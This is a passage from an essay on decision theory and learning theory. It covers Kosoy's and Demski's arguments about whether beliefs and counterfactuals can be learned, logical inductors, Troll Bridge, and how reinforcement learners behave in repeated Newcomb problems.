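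After 100 safe pulls, testing the second lever takes 101 pulls in a row. If it pays nothing, the agent has earned $100 in 201 rounds, when it could have earned $201. An agent that eventually gives up testing will miss out on the $2 if s is large enough, but if the second lever never pays, an agent that keeps testing will see its average fall below 50 cents over and over again. No policy therefore does well under every hypothesis. If we remove the hypothesis that the second lever never pays, the agent can safely keep testing and the class becomes learnable, although none of the remaining environments is value-stable. Value-stability is therefore sufficient for learnability but not necessary, and removing a single hypothesis can make a class learnable even though the remaining hypotheses keep the same form.

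Countability also matters, because an uncountable class can be unlearnable even if it has no traps. Suppose an agent earns $1 each time it correctly predicts the next term in a sequence of zeros and ones, and its class contains every possible sequence. The agent can't fall into a trap, because nothing it does affects the sequence. But for any fixed prediction rule, some sequence makes every prediction wrong.

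For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter give a weaker guarantee. Under conditions like those above, a single policy can earn at least the average reward that would still be attainable after the worst possible history. For the machine that jams forever, that amount is zero, so the guarantee is useless.

These theorems also assume realizability. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, had done little work on what to do without that assumption.

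### Objections to the premises

"Model-free" learning programs are a possible counterexample to the claim that every theory of choice needs a form of belief, because they learn which actions to take without predicting what the actions will lead to. Demski doubts that they do without assumptions about the world. They typically rely on someone dividing their experience into separate episodes, such as games of chess, so that the result of each game reflects only the moves in that game. An animal can't divide up its life like that. The assumption that one episode doesn't affect the next amounts to a belief, although the programmer holds it, not the program.

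Learning theory also assumes a particular form of belief. To define regret, we need to know what each policy would earn in the agent's environment, so we treat the environment as a function from policies to rewards. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that an agent that is part of its world faces an environment that "is not of type 'function'", and that its models must fit inside the world they describe. Kosoy's first premise therefore applies to her own approach too.

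She also points out that decision problems usually describe the situation from a bystander's position. "Omega can predict the player" makes sense to someone watching both of them, but it is harder to say what it means for the player. Kosoy suggests asking what beliefs Alice, who is watching, should expect Bob to learn if her beliefs about the world are right. We would then work out Bob's beliefs from a description of his situation instead of assuming them.

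#### Beliefs from evolution or a designer

An agent doesn't have to learn its beliefs itself. An animal can inherit them, and a programmer can build them into a machine. Inheritance can even deal with traps. Suppose each member of a species has to start by pulling one of two levers, and the left lever is fatal for all of them. No individual can safely find out which lever is fatal. But if half of them pull each lever, all the survivors will have pulled the right one, and their offspring may inherit the habit.

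Demski replies that anything built like an agent is unlikely to exist without some kind of learning process among its causes. He wonders whether an agent that acts intelligently once, in isolation, would have to be a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by a chance arrangement of particles. If he is right, an animal's beliefs would come from evolution, and a machine's would come from its designer, who had to learn them from something.

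This works as a reply about evidence. If no experience could ever bear on some feature of a belief, then the designer couldn't have learned it either, and natural selection couldn't have favoured animals for getting it right, so inheriting the belief from either source provides no evidence for it. But the designer might have guessed correctly, even though nobody could tell a correct guess from a wrong one. A machine built on a correct guess can follow a theory's advice as well as a machine that has learned, so Kosoy's conclusion is too strong if it means that such a theory is useless to every real agent.

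#### An idealisation, as in calculus

Chris Leong, another commenter under Finnveden's post, objected that using a model in which learning and choosing are separate doesn't commit us to thinking they really are. In calculus we treat space as infinitely divisible. We can use calculus to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is infinitely divisible, because the formula only has to work as an approximation.

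We can check the approximation for the sphere. If we cut a ball into ten slices of equal thickness and treat each slice as a flat disc as wide as the middle of the slice, we overestimate the volume by 0.5%. With a hundred slices, the error is 0.005%. The idealisation is harmless because the error disappears as the slices get thinner.

The same check works for the bandit. A static theorist who knows that the right lever is good says to pull right, and a good learner ends up pulling right nearly every time. But according to Kosoy, an agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there, and so takes one box. If she is right, more experience won't bring the agent closer to the causal decision theorist's advice to take both. Leong's objection therefore shows that we can sometimes study choice separately from learning, but not that we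 can do so in Newcomb's problem, where the theories disagree.

#### Things the agent will never observe

The commenter who questioned Demski worried about things that people care about but will never see, such as what happens after their deaths. Suppose each pull of a lever in our bandit sends $1 or nothing to a stranger the agent never hears from. Both hypotheses now predict the same observations, so the probability that right is good stays at one half however long the agent plays. If the agent breaks ties by pulling left and the right lever is good, the stranger misses out on an average of 60 cents a round forever.

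Kosoy can reply that the form of the belief is still compatible with learning. The agent could have learned about this machine if it had been able to see the payments, and it may have seen similar machines pay out before. To apply that experience here, it has to assume that unseen machines work like the ones it has seen. This assumption would come from its prior, which her concession allows.

So the objection doesn't refute her claim about form, but it does weaken the case for performance as a general standard for rational choice. The agent still has to pull one of the levers. If its prior makes "left is good" 70% likely, ordinary expected utility theory recommends the left lever. Learning theory doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever do better than this, and it gives no other recommendation.

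#### A standard without a method

A long sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone has a way to work it out. Similarly, a decision theory might specify which choice is right for someone with certain beliefs without explaining how people acquire beliefs or find the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory in roughly this modest way.

A learning theorist might answer that a standard nobody can meet is little help in comparing agents that all fall short of it, and that regret is more useful because it measures how far short each agent falls. But regret is itself a standard, not a method. It also depends on a static theory, because we can calculate the benchmark V\*(h, T) only if we already know what each policy would bring about under h.

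In Newcomb's problem, that is what the theories dispute. Demski and Kosoy met the same difficulty in discussing an agent that cares mainly about immediate rewards. Demski wanted a definition of regret on which this agent, having taken both boxes, could regret not having a one-boxing strategy. Kosoy thought it had nothing to regret, because in her version of the case one-boxing would have earned it less by its own valuation. The objection therefore succeeds, and learning theorists still need the standard, although they can add an account of how agents approach it.

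### Demski's argument about becoming rational

Demski has a separate reason for bringing learning into decision theory. In his reply to the commenter, he quoted one of the commenter's old questions. Under expected utility theory, we should act as if we were maximising expected utility, but what should we do if our actual preferences don't fit any prior and utility function? This is why he wanted rationality to be about how we adjust our position. The ideal can still serve as a "guiding star", but we also need to know how to use it to make those adjustments.

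One of his examples is *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. If you haven't calculated the trillionth digit of pi, it seems reasonable to give a probability of 1/10 that it is a seven. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so the standard laws of probability require 0 or 1. Someone who obeyed those laws would have to know every mathematical consequence of what they believed. Logical induction allows an agent's beliefs to break the laws at any given time, and includes a principle for bringing the beliefs closer to obeying them as the agent keeps thinking.

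Evolutionary game theory is another example. Suppose each member of a population hunts either stag or hare, and they meet in random pairs. A hare hunter always gets 3. A stag hunter gets 4 if the other is hunting stag too, and nothing otherwise. Everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hare, since in either case nobody would gain by switching alone. If successful strategies spread because others copy them, we can also work out which equilibrium the population will reach. Stag hunters earn more than hare hunters only when they make up over three quarters of the population. If they start at 70%, stag hunting will die out, although everyone would have been better off hunting stag.

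Looking only at the equilibria would miss this, as well as populations that never settle down. That can happen when the strategies are rock, paper and scissors, and each in turn becomes the one to copy. Demski compares Bayesian learning to the same process, because better hypotheses gain probability at the expense of worse ones. He doesn't think the process is a complete model for artificial agents, which needn't exist in populations.

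His last example starts from the *complete class theorem*. Roughly, according to the theorem, an agent with no Pareto improvements left to make acts as if it were maximising expected utility with some prior. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes things better in at least one respect and worse in none. Suppose one plan earns $2 whichever lever is good, and another earns $3 if the left lever is good and $2 if the right lever is good. An agent can switch to the second plan without any idea which lever is good.

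Demski proposes treating the improvements themselves as rationality, so that an agent could start without a fixed prior or utility function and develop them over time. He admits this is too simple. If an agent has several parts with different aims, a part shouldn't accept every improvement it is offered, because it might get a better deal by bargaining.

These examples don't help decide between causal and evidential decision theory, and they don't show that either assumes an unlearnable form of belief. Demski's point applies even to an agent with perfectly good beliefs, because it may not yet have learned how to respond to them. He therefore thinks we can't realistically expect an agent with limited computing power to make the best choice given its uncertainty, only to move in the right direction over time, "if nothing kills us".

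A researcher discussing agents with Demski thought this was the wrong place to start. People could see that cats pursued goals, and learned much about what cats want and can do, long before anyone knew about evolution. He argued that we should likewise first understand how a system takes in information and acts on it once, and only then ask what processes produce such systems. Otherwise we won't know what the theory of those processes is meant to explain.

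Demski agreed that a static theory can be easier to work out first. But he thought the example overstated the case, because cats don't get everything right on the first try. He also thought researchers had neglected learning because it was harder to analyse. He acknowledged a weakness in his own approach, which is that long-run results imply little about finite problems. He had sometimes described learning as the easy version of the problem, and single decisions as the hard case to consider later.

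## Whether causes and the results of untaken actions can be learned

An onlooker can see both Omega and the player, but the player only makes a choice, opens a box and finds money in it or doesn't. So anything she learns about Omega from experience must be a belief about what she will find if she makes a given choice.

Kosoy proposes to treat beliefs about what would follow from each action an agent might take as basic. The agent's hypotheses include these beliefs from the outset, as if the agent had free will. Other theories start with a description of the world and derive counterfactuals from it, by conditioning or by deleting arrows in a causal graph.

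Alice, the onlooker, can use this to work out what Bob will learn. Suppose she knows that Omega fills or empties the first box before Bob chooses, and that it predicts his choice correctly 99% of the time. Bob will then find the box full in 99% of the rounds in which he takes it alone, so she should expect him to learn "if I take one box, it will almost certainly be full". Alice thinks this is false as a claim about physical causes, but it accurately predicts what Bob will see.

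Demski and Garrabrant are less satisfied with this approach. Whoever writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole for the agent, and Demski and Garrabrant consider that division most of the work. An agent inside the world can't observe how its surroundings depend on it. They also think that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't resolve the mystery, because intelligent agents do *something* when they make decisions, and we still don't know what. Kosoy's proposal doesn't explain that either, but it does let us check how much an agent could learn from its own records.

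### One record, two diagrams

Suppose the player has played 1,000 rounds and kept count:

| | First box full | First box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She took the first box only | 495 | 5 |
| She took both boxes | 5 | 495 |

One causal diagram that fits has an arrow from her choice to the contents of the box, as with the attendant. Another has no arrow between them, but has arrows to both from her disposition in that round. In this second diagram, she is disposed to take one box in half the rounds and always acts on her disposition, which Omega reads correctly 99% of the time. Both diagrams predict these frequencies exactly, so more rounds wouldn't help her choose between them, although causal decision theory's advice depends on which is right.

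She could appeal to the order of events. If she watches Omega seal the box before she chooses, and causes never come after their effects, the first diagram is wrong. Her experience of ordinary boxes may give her good grounds for that principle. But if she had only the rounds with Omega to go on, she would have no reason to adopt it.

### What a coin can reveal

Randomising is the usual way to tell whether one thing causes another or the two share a common cause. In a drug trial, doctors assign patients to treatments at random so that nothing about a patient can influence both the treatment and the recovery. The player can similarly toss a coin and take one box on heads and both on tails. Her choice then depends on the coin instead of her leanings, so if only her leanings connected her choice to the contents, the connection should disappear.

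Whether it does depends on whether Omega can foresee how the coin will land. If Omega can, it also foresees the act, and the new record will look like the old one. By the standards of a drug trial, Alice will then have shown that her choice causes the contents. She would call that result misleading, but a better coin won't help if Omega foresees that one too.

Now suppose Omega knows only the *probability* with which she will take one box, and fills the box with that same probability. She tries three coins with different biases, for 1,000 rounds each. On average, she will get:

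| Chance of taking one box | One box, full | One box, empty | Both, full | Both, empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | $100,900 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | $500,500 |
| 90% | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | $900,100 |

Within each row, the box is full equally often whichever choice she made, so taking both boxes earns her an extra $1,000. Across rows, the box is full more often when she was more likely to take only one box. She can therefore learn that the contents depend on her policy and not on her act. The experiment works this time because the common cause is the bias of the coin, which she can set and write down. If she lost her notes and pooled the first and last rows, she would find the box full in 82% of the rounds in which she took one box and 18% of the rounds in which she took both, and two diagrams would again fit the same record.

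The player may not have a coin whose toss Omega can't foresee. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. People are harder to predict, but they fall into patterns. One online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against humans had won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that even if nobody can predict the toss, the decision to toss a coin is as predictable as any other. A predictor could treat coin-tossers differently from everyone else, and then the player would learn only about coin-tossers from her experiment.

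### The action the agent never takes

An evidential decision theorist doesn't need to know what causes what, but she does need the probability of each outcome given each action. If she took one box in all 1,000 rounds, she has no data on what happens to people who take both. She can assign any probabilities to the outcomes of taking both without contradicting anything she has seen.

The *5-and-10 problem* shows how badly this can go. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant gives this problem to an agent that gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It sets the probabilities like prices in a market where simulated traders bet on the statements, and bets pay out when a statement is proved. It chooses prices so that no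 trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The agent faces the choice again and again, and each time takes the bill with the higher expected value given that it takes that bill. Garrabrant shows that some logical inductors would make it take the $5 forever:

1. One trader starts out with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and next to nothing if it takes the $10.
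2. These bets are conditional, so the market refunds them if the condition turns out to be false.
3. The trader has enough money to set the prices, so the agent expects more from the $5 and takes it.
4. The bet about the $5 was accurate, and the market refunds the bet about the $10. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same next time.

In the post's discussion, one researcher conceded that a single rich trader is a worst case, chosen because the ordinary behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse. But the example doesn't depend on anything peculiar to markets. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketches a scheme in which traders make a separate forecast for each possible action. The scheme can score only the forecast for the action the agent takes, and Benson-Tilsen expected it to have much the same problem.

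Another commenter observed that the agent in Garrabrant's example could solve the problem by proving that taking the $10 gets it $10, if the inductor gave probability 1 to whatever it had proved. He added that the example stands in for harder cases, where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

Proof has pitfalls of its own. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of the following statement, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10:

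*If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.*

Suppose the statement has a proof. Then the agent will find it and take the $5. This makes the first half of the statement true, and the second half is also true because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By *Löb's theorem*, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So the agent finds a proof of the statement and takes the $5. It makes no mistake in logic, and more time to think wouldn't change its choice.

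Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't help much either. In another of their examples, an agent nearly always takes the left-hand path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would act foolishly. If it always goes left for this reason, it will never learn what the right-hand path is like.

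### Exploring, and what it costs

The standard remedy is exploration, which means the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε in every round. It then has a record of each action's results, so a trader who undervalues the $10 will lose money whenever the agent takes it. With this change, Garrabrant's agent ends up taking the $10 in all but at most a fraction ε of rounds.

If the agent explores by taking the $5 in 1% of rounds, it loses an average of 5 cents a round, which is a fair price. But some mistakes are worse than losing $5. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking a fatal action each round has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds.

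Demski would rather have an agent experiment only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he points out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. An agent that weighs the risks won't press a button it believes is dangerous. But if the button is actually harmless, the agent won't find out, so it gives up some of the guarantee that exploration was supposed to provide.

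A second problem remains even when every action is safe. Exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action *unpredictably*, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A theft that comes from random exploration may escape the interviewer's notice, or seem a one-off not worth punishing, so the agent's records, which are accurate but cover only exploratory thefts, will show that stealing is profitable. If the agent therefore makes stealing its policy, the interviewer will recognize that it would steal and turn it down.

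### Can experience correct a counterfactual?

So far, the agent has derived its counterfactuals from something else, such as a diagram or conditional probabilities. We could instead treat them as basic beliefs, as Kosoy does. Demski examines a permissive theory of this sort. It lets an agent believe almost anything about what it would have got by acting differently, as long as its counterfactual for the action it takes matches the result.

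He tries the theory on repeated Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one. Two hypotheses compete. According to the first, the contents stay as they are whatever the agent does. According to the second, they follow its choice. If the agent thinks itself equally likely to choose either way, the hypotheses predict:

| | Taking one box pays | Taking both pays |
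|---|---|---|
| Contents stay as they are | $5 | $6 |
| Contents follow the choice | $10 | $1 |

Suppose the agent takes one box and finds $10. The second hypothesis predicted this exactly and the first was off by $5, yet the agent need not shift towards the second. If the first hypothesis is right, the box happened to be full this time and taking both would have paid $11, rather than the $1 that the second hypothesis implies. No later observation can show which figure is correct, and if the agent started out mostly believing the first hypothesis, its estimate of that payoff settles near $11. In a logical inductor, traders who bet on $1 would permanently lose their money, even though their hypothesis gave the better forecast.

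If the market refunded bets about the action not taken, the second hypothesis would profit and the agent would learn to take one box. So whether experience can correct the agent depends on how the market settles those bets. Demski had not proved that the first hypothesis stays dominant forever, and he invited others to check. His collaborator Sam Eisenstat at one point defended the agent on the grounds that it might reasonably suspect Omega of rewarding it for taking one box only when it does so as an experiment, a suspicion that no experiment could disprove.

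### Betting against a causal decision theorist

If an agent's counterfactual expectations had to equal its conditional ones, the agent could estimate its counterfactual expectations from its records, at least for actions it sometimes takes. Demski argues that the two must be equal, because otherwise a bookmaker can take the agent's money.

Return to the original sums, with Omega right 99% of the time. The player expects to take both boxes but gives herself a 1% chance of taking one. Her credence that the first box is full is then 1.98%. By intervening, she values taking one box at $19,800, and by conditioning, at $990,000. The bookmaker proceeds in two steps:

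1. Before she decides, he offers her a contract for $2. If she takes one box, he will pay her whatever she finds in it minus $19,800 (so she pays him $19,800 if it is empty). If she takes both, the contract is void. She values it using her ordinary probabilities, as 1% of $970,200, or $9,702, and buys it.
2. While she is deciding, he offers to buy it back for $1. She now evaluates her options by intervening. If she takes both boxes, the contract is void. If she takes one, she expects $19,800 from the box and so nothing from the contract. She is better off with the dollar either way, so she sells.

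She loses a dollar whichever boxes she takes, and the bookmaker knew nothing that she didn't. The same trick works for any action that has a nonzero probability and whose two expectations differ. Demski concludes only that the two expectations should agree, not that an agent should calculate one from the other.

A causal decision theorist can answer that a rational player *knows* she will take both boxes, so the contract is worthless to her and she won't buy it. Demski accepts this but thinks that real agents are rarely so certain. A commenter questioned where the 1% comes from. If it is the chance that the player's hand will slip, all of the contract's value comes from the slips, so deciding to take both boxes gives her no reason to call it worthless. Demski agreed that an agent like this could avoid the loss, but replied that someone who follows causal decision theory while unsure of what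 she will do would still sell.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show how a seller could profit from a causal decision theorist without a side bet. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She can't have predicted that he would buy both, so he must think at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of containing money. By his calculation, buying that box gains him at least 50 cents on average. But the boxes he buys contain money only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 25 cents. In an extended version, he pays 20 cents the day before to have the offer withdrawn, although he could have refused both offers for free.

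If this buyer buys each box half the time, and she always predicts that he will buy one or the other, each box is full half the time. His credences are therefore accurate, and keeping records will only confirm them. He could learn not to buy from how often the box is full *given that he buys it*, but causal decision theory does not allow him to base his choice on that frequency.

Kosoy objects to standards of this general kind. In a discussion of logical induction, she asked Demski why an agent should care whether traders could exploit it if nobody in its environment can make those trades. Demski saw this as a real weakness, though he thought arguments from exploitation had been too fruitful to abandon. The objection is weaker against Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, because anyone who can predict the buyer well enough has a motive to become the seller.

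### Troll Bridge

Demski also describes a problem that counts against his own conclusion. *Troll Bridge*, whose results he credits to Eisenstat, is about an agent that wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10.

The agent conditions on each action and takes the better one. To avoid dividing by zero, it also has a "chicken rule": if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. The troll counts only this as a bad reason. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove, and it can reason as follows:

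1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Then I expect −10 from crossing, which is worse than staying put. If I cross anyway, it must be because of the chicken rule.
3. In that case, the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, it is true. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

The agent therefore never crosses, although it could have crossed safely by deciding that crossing was a good idea. It refuses because it is certain that the explosion would happen, not because it is cautious, so it would still refuse if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

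Experience doesn't clearly help either. In a version where the agent learns and explores, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore. Demski says that an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then discover the proof and stop. An earlier post, *Passing Troll Bridge*, called the argument "sketchy" as applied to logical inductors and suggested that they might get across after all. Demski later acknowledged that an agent with a looser relationship to logic can avoid the problem, but he didn't like a solution that would fail if the agent became better at reasoning.

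Some readers found the agent's reasoning sensible, because if it can cross only when its logic has failed, perhaps it should not cross. Demski compares this reasoning to rejecting a chess move because you would have to be crazy to play it, without first working out what the move leads to.

This is awkward for Demski because the agent does what his betting argument seems to require: its expectation for crossing equals its expectation conditional on crossing. He suggests letting the two expectations agree without calculating one from the other. Suppose the agent starts with a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing, and a proof that crossing is bad wouldn't change it. Then even if there were such a proof, the agent would cross because it expected to gain, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Step 2 fails, so the agent never gets its proof, and its conditional expectation can stay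 at 10 too. Because the two expectations match, the bookmaker can't exploit the agent. Demski hadn't constructed a full theory that behaves this way.

#### Kosoy's reply

In the comments, Kosoy connected Demski's questions to *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel. Its agents have hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, and they choose by the worst case that each hypothesis allows. Demski had written that he didn't know how to discuss the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory in infra-Bayesian terms. Kosoy pointed him to a new result that allows the theory's hypotheses to be read as joint beliefs about actions and observations, much like an evidential decision theorist's.

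Kosoy also asked for an example in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly because it doesn't respect logic the way the agent in Troll Bridge does. Demski had none, and said he wasn't claiming that such an agent would be defective. He compared it to an ordinary reinforcement learner, which doesn't look for proofs. If the troll punishes only exploration, a learner that starts out optimistic about crossing will keep crossing forever, and a pessimistic one may never learn to cross. The pessimistic learner fails because of an unlucky prior, rather than because of a proof that dooms every agent. Demski thought it plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would cope with Troll Bridge by discarding any hypothesis that did badly there. But he wanted to know what the correct reasoning is, and an agent can succeed by trial and error without our learning what that is. Kosoy suggested studying the problem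 in an infra-Bayesian version of the logic of provability, but didn't know what would come of it.

### What experience can fix in each form of belief

| Form of belief | What experience can fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution | How often each outcome follows actions the agent keeps taking | Probabilities given actions it never takes |
| Causal diagram | The effects of anything the agent can set at random without being foreseen | Whether the act or a common cause fixes the contents, if the predictor foresees the act |
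| Map from policies to histories | The results of policies it has tried and recorded separately | The results of policies it hasn't tried |
| Diagram with the decision function | What accompanies the outputs the function has returned | What would accompany an output it never returns |

Kosoy's criticism is strongest against the causal diagram. When Omega foresees the player's act, the only reason to take both boxes is that no arrow runs from her choice to their contents, and she could not learn that from her dealings with Omega. The belief would have to come from her prior or from her experience of things that don't predict her. If Omega knows only the probabilities of her choices, she can learn that the arrow is missing, and she will also learn that she earns more by making one-boxing more probable.

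The results of untried actions are a problem for all four forms and for Kosoy's basic counterfactuals. An agent can learn what an action does by trying it, if the possible losses are tolerable and nothing in its environment responds differently to an experiment than to a settled habit. Otherwise it has to rely on its prior.

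## What reinforcement learners do when Newcomb's problem is repeated

When Newcomb's problem repeats, the player can try both choices repeatedly and learn what tends to follow each. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm will end up taking one box, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money", and will come to believe that its choice put the money in the box. In a later comment, she limited the claim to virtually any reasonable algorithm.

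Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that a large family of standard algorithms cannot settle on one-boxing. Their result is about a different predictor from the one in the earlier claim, so the two only appear to conflict.

Both apply to *value learners*, which keep an estimate of how much reward follows each action. These estimates are called Q-values. After each round, the learner moves the estimate for the action it took, a, some of the way towards the reward it received:

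new Q(a) = old Q(a) + α × (reward − old Q(a)).

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. When a problem has several states, the learner keeps a separate Q-value for each action in each state, and its updates also include the discounted value of the state it reaches next. Newcomb's problem has only one state, so the learner's entire belief about it consists of two Q-values, one for each action, and doesn't represent Omega, the boxes or what causes what.

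The learner also needs a way to choose actions. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that with probability ε it tries another one. A *softmax* learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is called the "temperature". When β is high it chooses almost at random, and as β falls it increasingly favours the action with the highest Q-value.

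### When Omega foresees the act

Bell and colleagues use smaller sums than the original story does. The box that always contains money holds $5, and the other holds $10 or nothing. Suppose Omega predicts the learner's actual choice with 90% accuracy, whichever choice the learner makes. Then taking one box pays 0.9 × $10 = $9 on average, and taking both pays 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $15 = $6.

These averages don't depend on how often the learner takes one box, so the problem is an ordinary bandit with two levers. Any learner that tries both enough times will come to prefer the one that pays $9. Kosoy's claim holds here, and Bell and colleagues agree that standard reinforcement learning covers this version.

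The result depends on the payoffs as well as on how the agent learns. If Omega is right with probability c, taking one box yields 10c on average and taking both yields 15 − 10c, so one-boxing is better only when c is above 75%. With the original payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold was 50.05%.

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran an experiment of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their story, an underwater robot must decide whether to repair a leaking oil well, and its payoff depends on a prediction. The robot loses 2,000 or 4,000 if it repairs the leak, and 1,000 or 3,000 if it doesn't. If we add 4,000 to each payoff and divide by 200, we get the payoffs above, with repairing as one-boxing.

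Two ε-greedy value learners ran for 10,000 rounds at each level of accuracy, with results averaged over 50 runs. Both learned to repair only when accuracy was above about 75%. Near that threshold, one of them chose more or less at random, which reduced its reward only slightly because the two actions yielded nearly the same amount.

Meyer and colleagues also put the learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the other player cooperated with a fixed probability, independent of the robot's choice. When each robot received only its own payoff, the learners stopped repairing. So the same algorithm can learn either of the actions that decision theorists argue about, depending on whether its choices are correlated with the other player's.

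### When Omega knows only the probabilities

Bell and colleagues study an Omega that knows how likely the learner is to take one box but not what it will do, like the Omega the player tested with her three coins. They consider this kind of Omega more realistic for AI systems, because such systems can at least act pseudo-randomly and anyone with the source code may be able to work out the probabilities. Kosoy had pointed out that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits.

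Their general model is the *Newcomblike decision process*. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a discount factor and two rules, both of which may involve chance:

- T(s, a, π) gives the next state.
- R(s, a, s′, π) gives the reward.

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and π the policy, which in this model gives the probability of each action in each state. If we delete π from both rules, we get a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The rules also cover actions to which π gives probability zero, so the reward for such an action is still defined.

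Bell and colleagues give the practical example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving may well look better in this trial, because it prevents accidents and adds little to travel time. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they drive carefully, other drivers may cut in front of them, and journeys will take much longer than in the trial.

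In their version of Newcomb's problem, Omega fills the $10 box with probability p, where p is the probability that the learner takes one box. One box is then worth 10p on average. Both boxes are worth 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Chance of taking one box (p) | Value of one box | Value of both | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
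| 0 | $0 | $5 | $5.00 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $10 | $7.50 |
| 0.9 | $9 | $14 | $9.50 |
| 1 | $10 | $15 | $10.00 |

The best policy is always to take one box. But in every row, taking both boxes is worth $5 more than taking one, and a value learner compares the numbers within a row.

A softmax learner will therefore earn less as it learns, provided its temperature falls slowly enough for its estimates to adjust. At a temperature of 50, it takes one box 48% of the time and earns about $7.38 a round. At a temperature of 5, it takes one box 27% of the time and earns $6.34. At a temperature of 1, it almost always takes both boxes and earns $5.03.

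Some reinforcement learners don't estimate the value of each action. They adjust their probabilities directly, making an action more likely if high rewards tend to follow it. Bell and colleagues left these learners for further work, but we can calculate what the usual method would do here. It would lower p, the probability of one-boxing, because one-boxing is worth $5 less than two-boxing at the current policy. This would reduce the average reward, which is 5 + 5p. The method leaves out the effect of p on Omega's prediction, which is worth $10 per unit of p and would outweigh the $5.

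Kosoy had noticed this second kind of predictor in 2019. She called the variant more difficult, because "it is hard for the agent to discover this behavior empirically", and compared it to counterfactual mugging. She thought a hypothesis that describes only part of the environment might capture the predictor's behavior, but that an agent would find that hypothesis hard to learn. Her sweeping claim about reinforcement learners therefore applies to an Omega that predicts acts, and not necessarily to this second kind.

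### Policies that a learner can settle on

Let q_π(a) be the true value of action a when the agent follows policy π. Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest q_π of all the available actions. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is strongly ratifiable, because at p = 0 taking both boxes is worth $5 and taking only one is worth nothing. No other policy is strongly ratifiable, because any policy that sometimes takes one box takes an action worth $5 less than the alternative.

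The term comes from philosophy, where ratificationists hold that a decision is rational only if the act it selects looks best given that one has made that decision, though other philosophers disagree. In Bell and colleagues' model, the policy is the decision and the action drawn from it is the act. Fixing the policy also fixes the chance that the box is full, so the test is close to the comparison a causal decision theorist makes.

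Their main theorem is that if a value learner's policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that in the long run the learner almost always takes an action whose estimated value is at or near the highest, and that if its policy converges, its estimates approach the true values for that policy. Q-learning, the best-known method, meets the second assumption if the learner tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates shrink suitably, and small changes in the policy have only small effects on the environment.

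To see why the theorem holds, suppose a learner settled on taking one box. It would still try taking both now and then, so its estimates would approach $10 for one box and $15 for both. It would then start taking both, which means it hadn't settled on taking one.

If small changes in the policy have only small effects, there is at least one strongly ratifiable policy. Each policy π has a set of policies that use only actions that are best when the agent follows π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if it belongs to its own set, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one does. There can be several. For example, if two copies of a learner each get $2 when both choose A, $1 when both choose B and nothing otherwise, always choosing B is ratifiable even though always choosing A pays twice as much.

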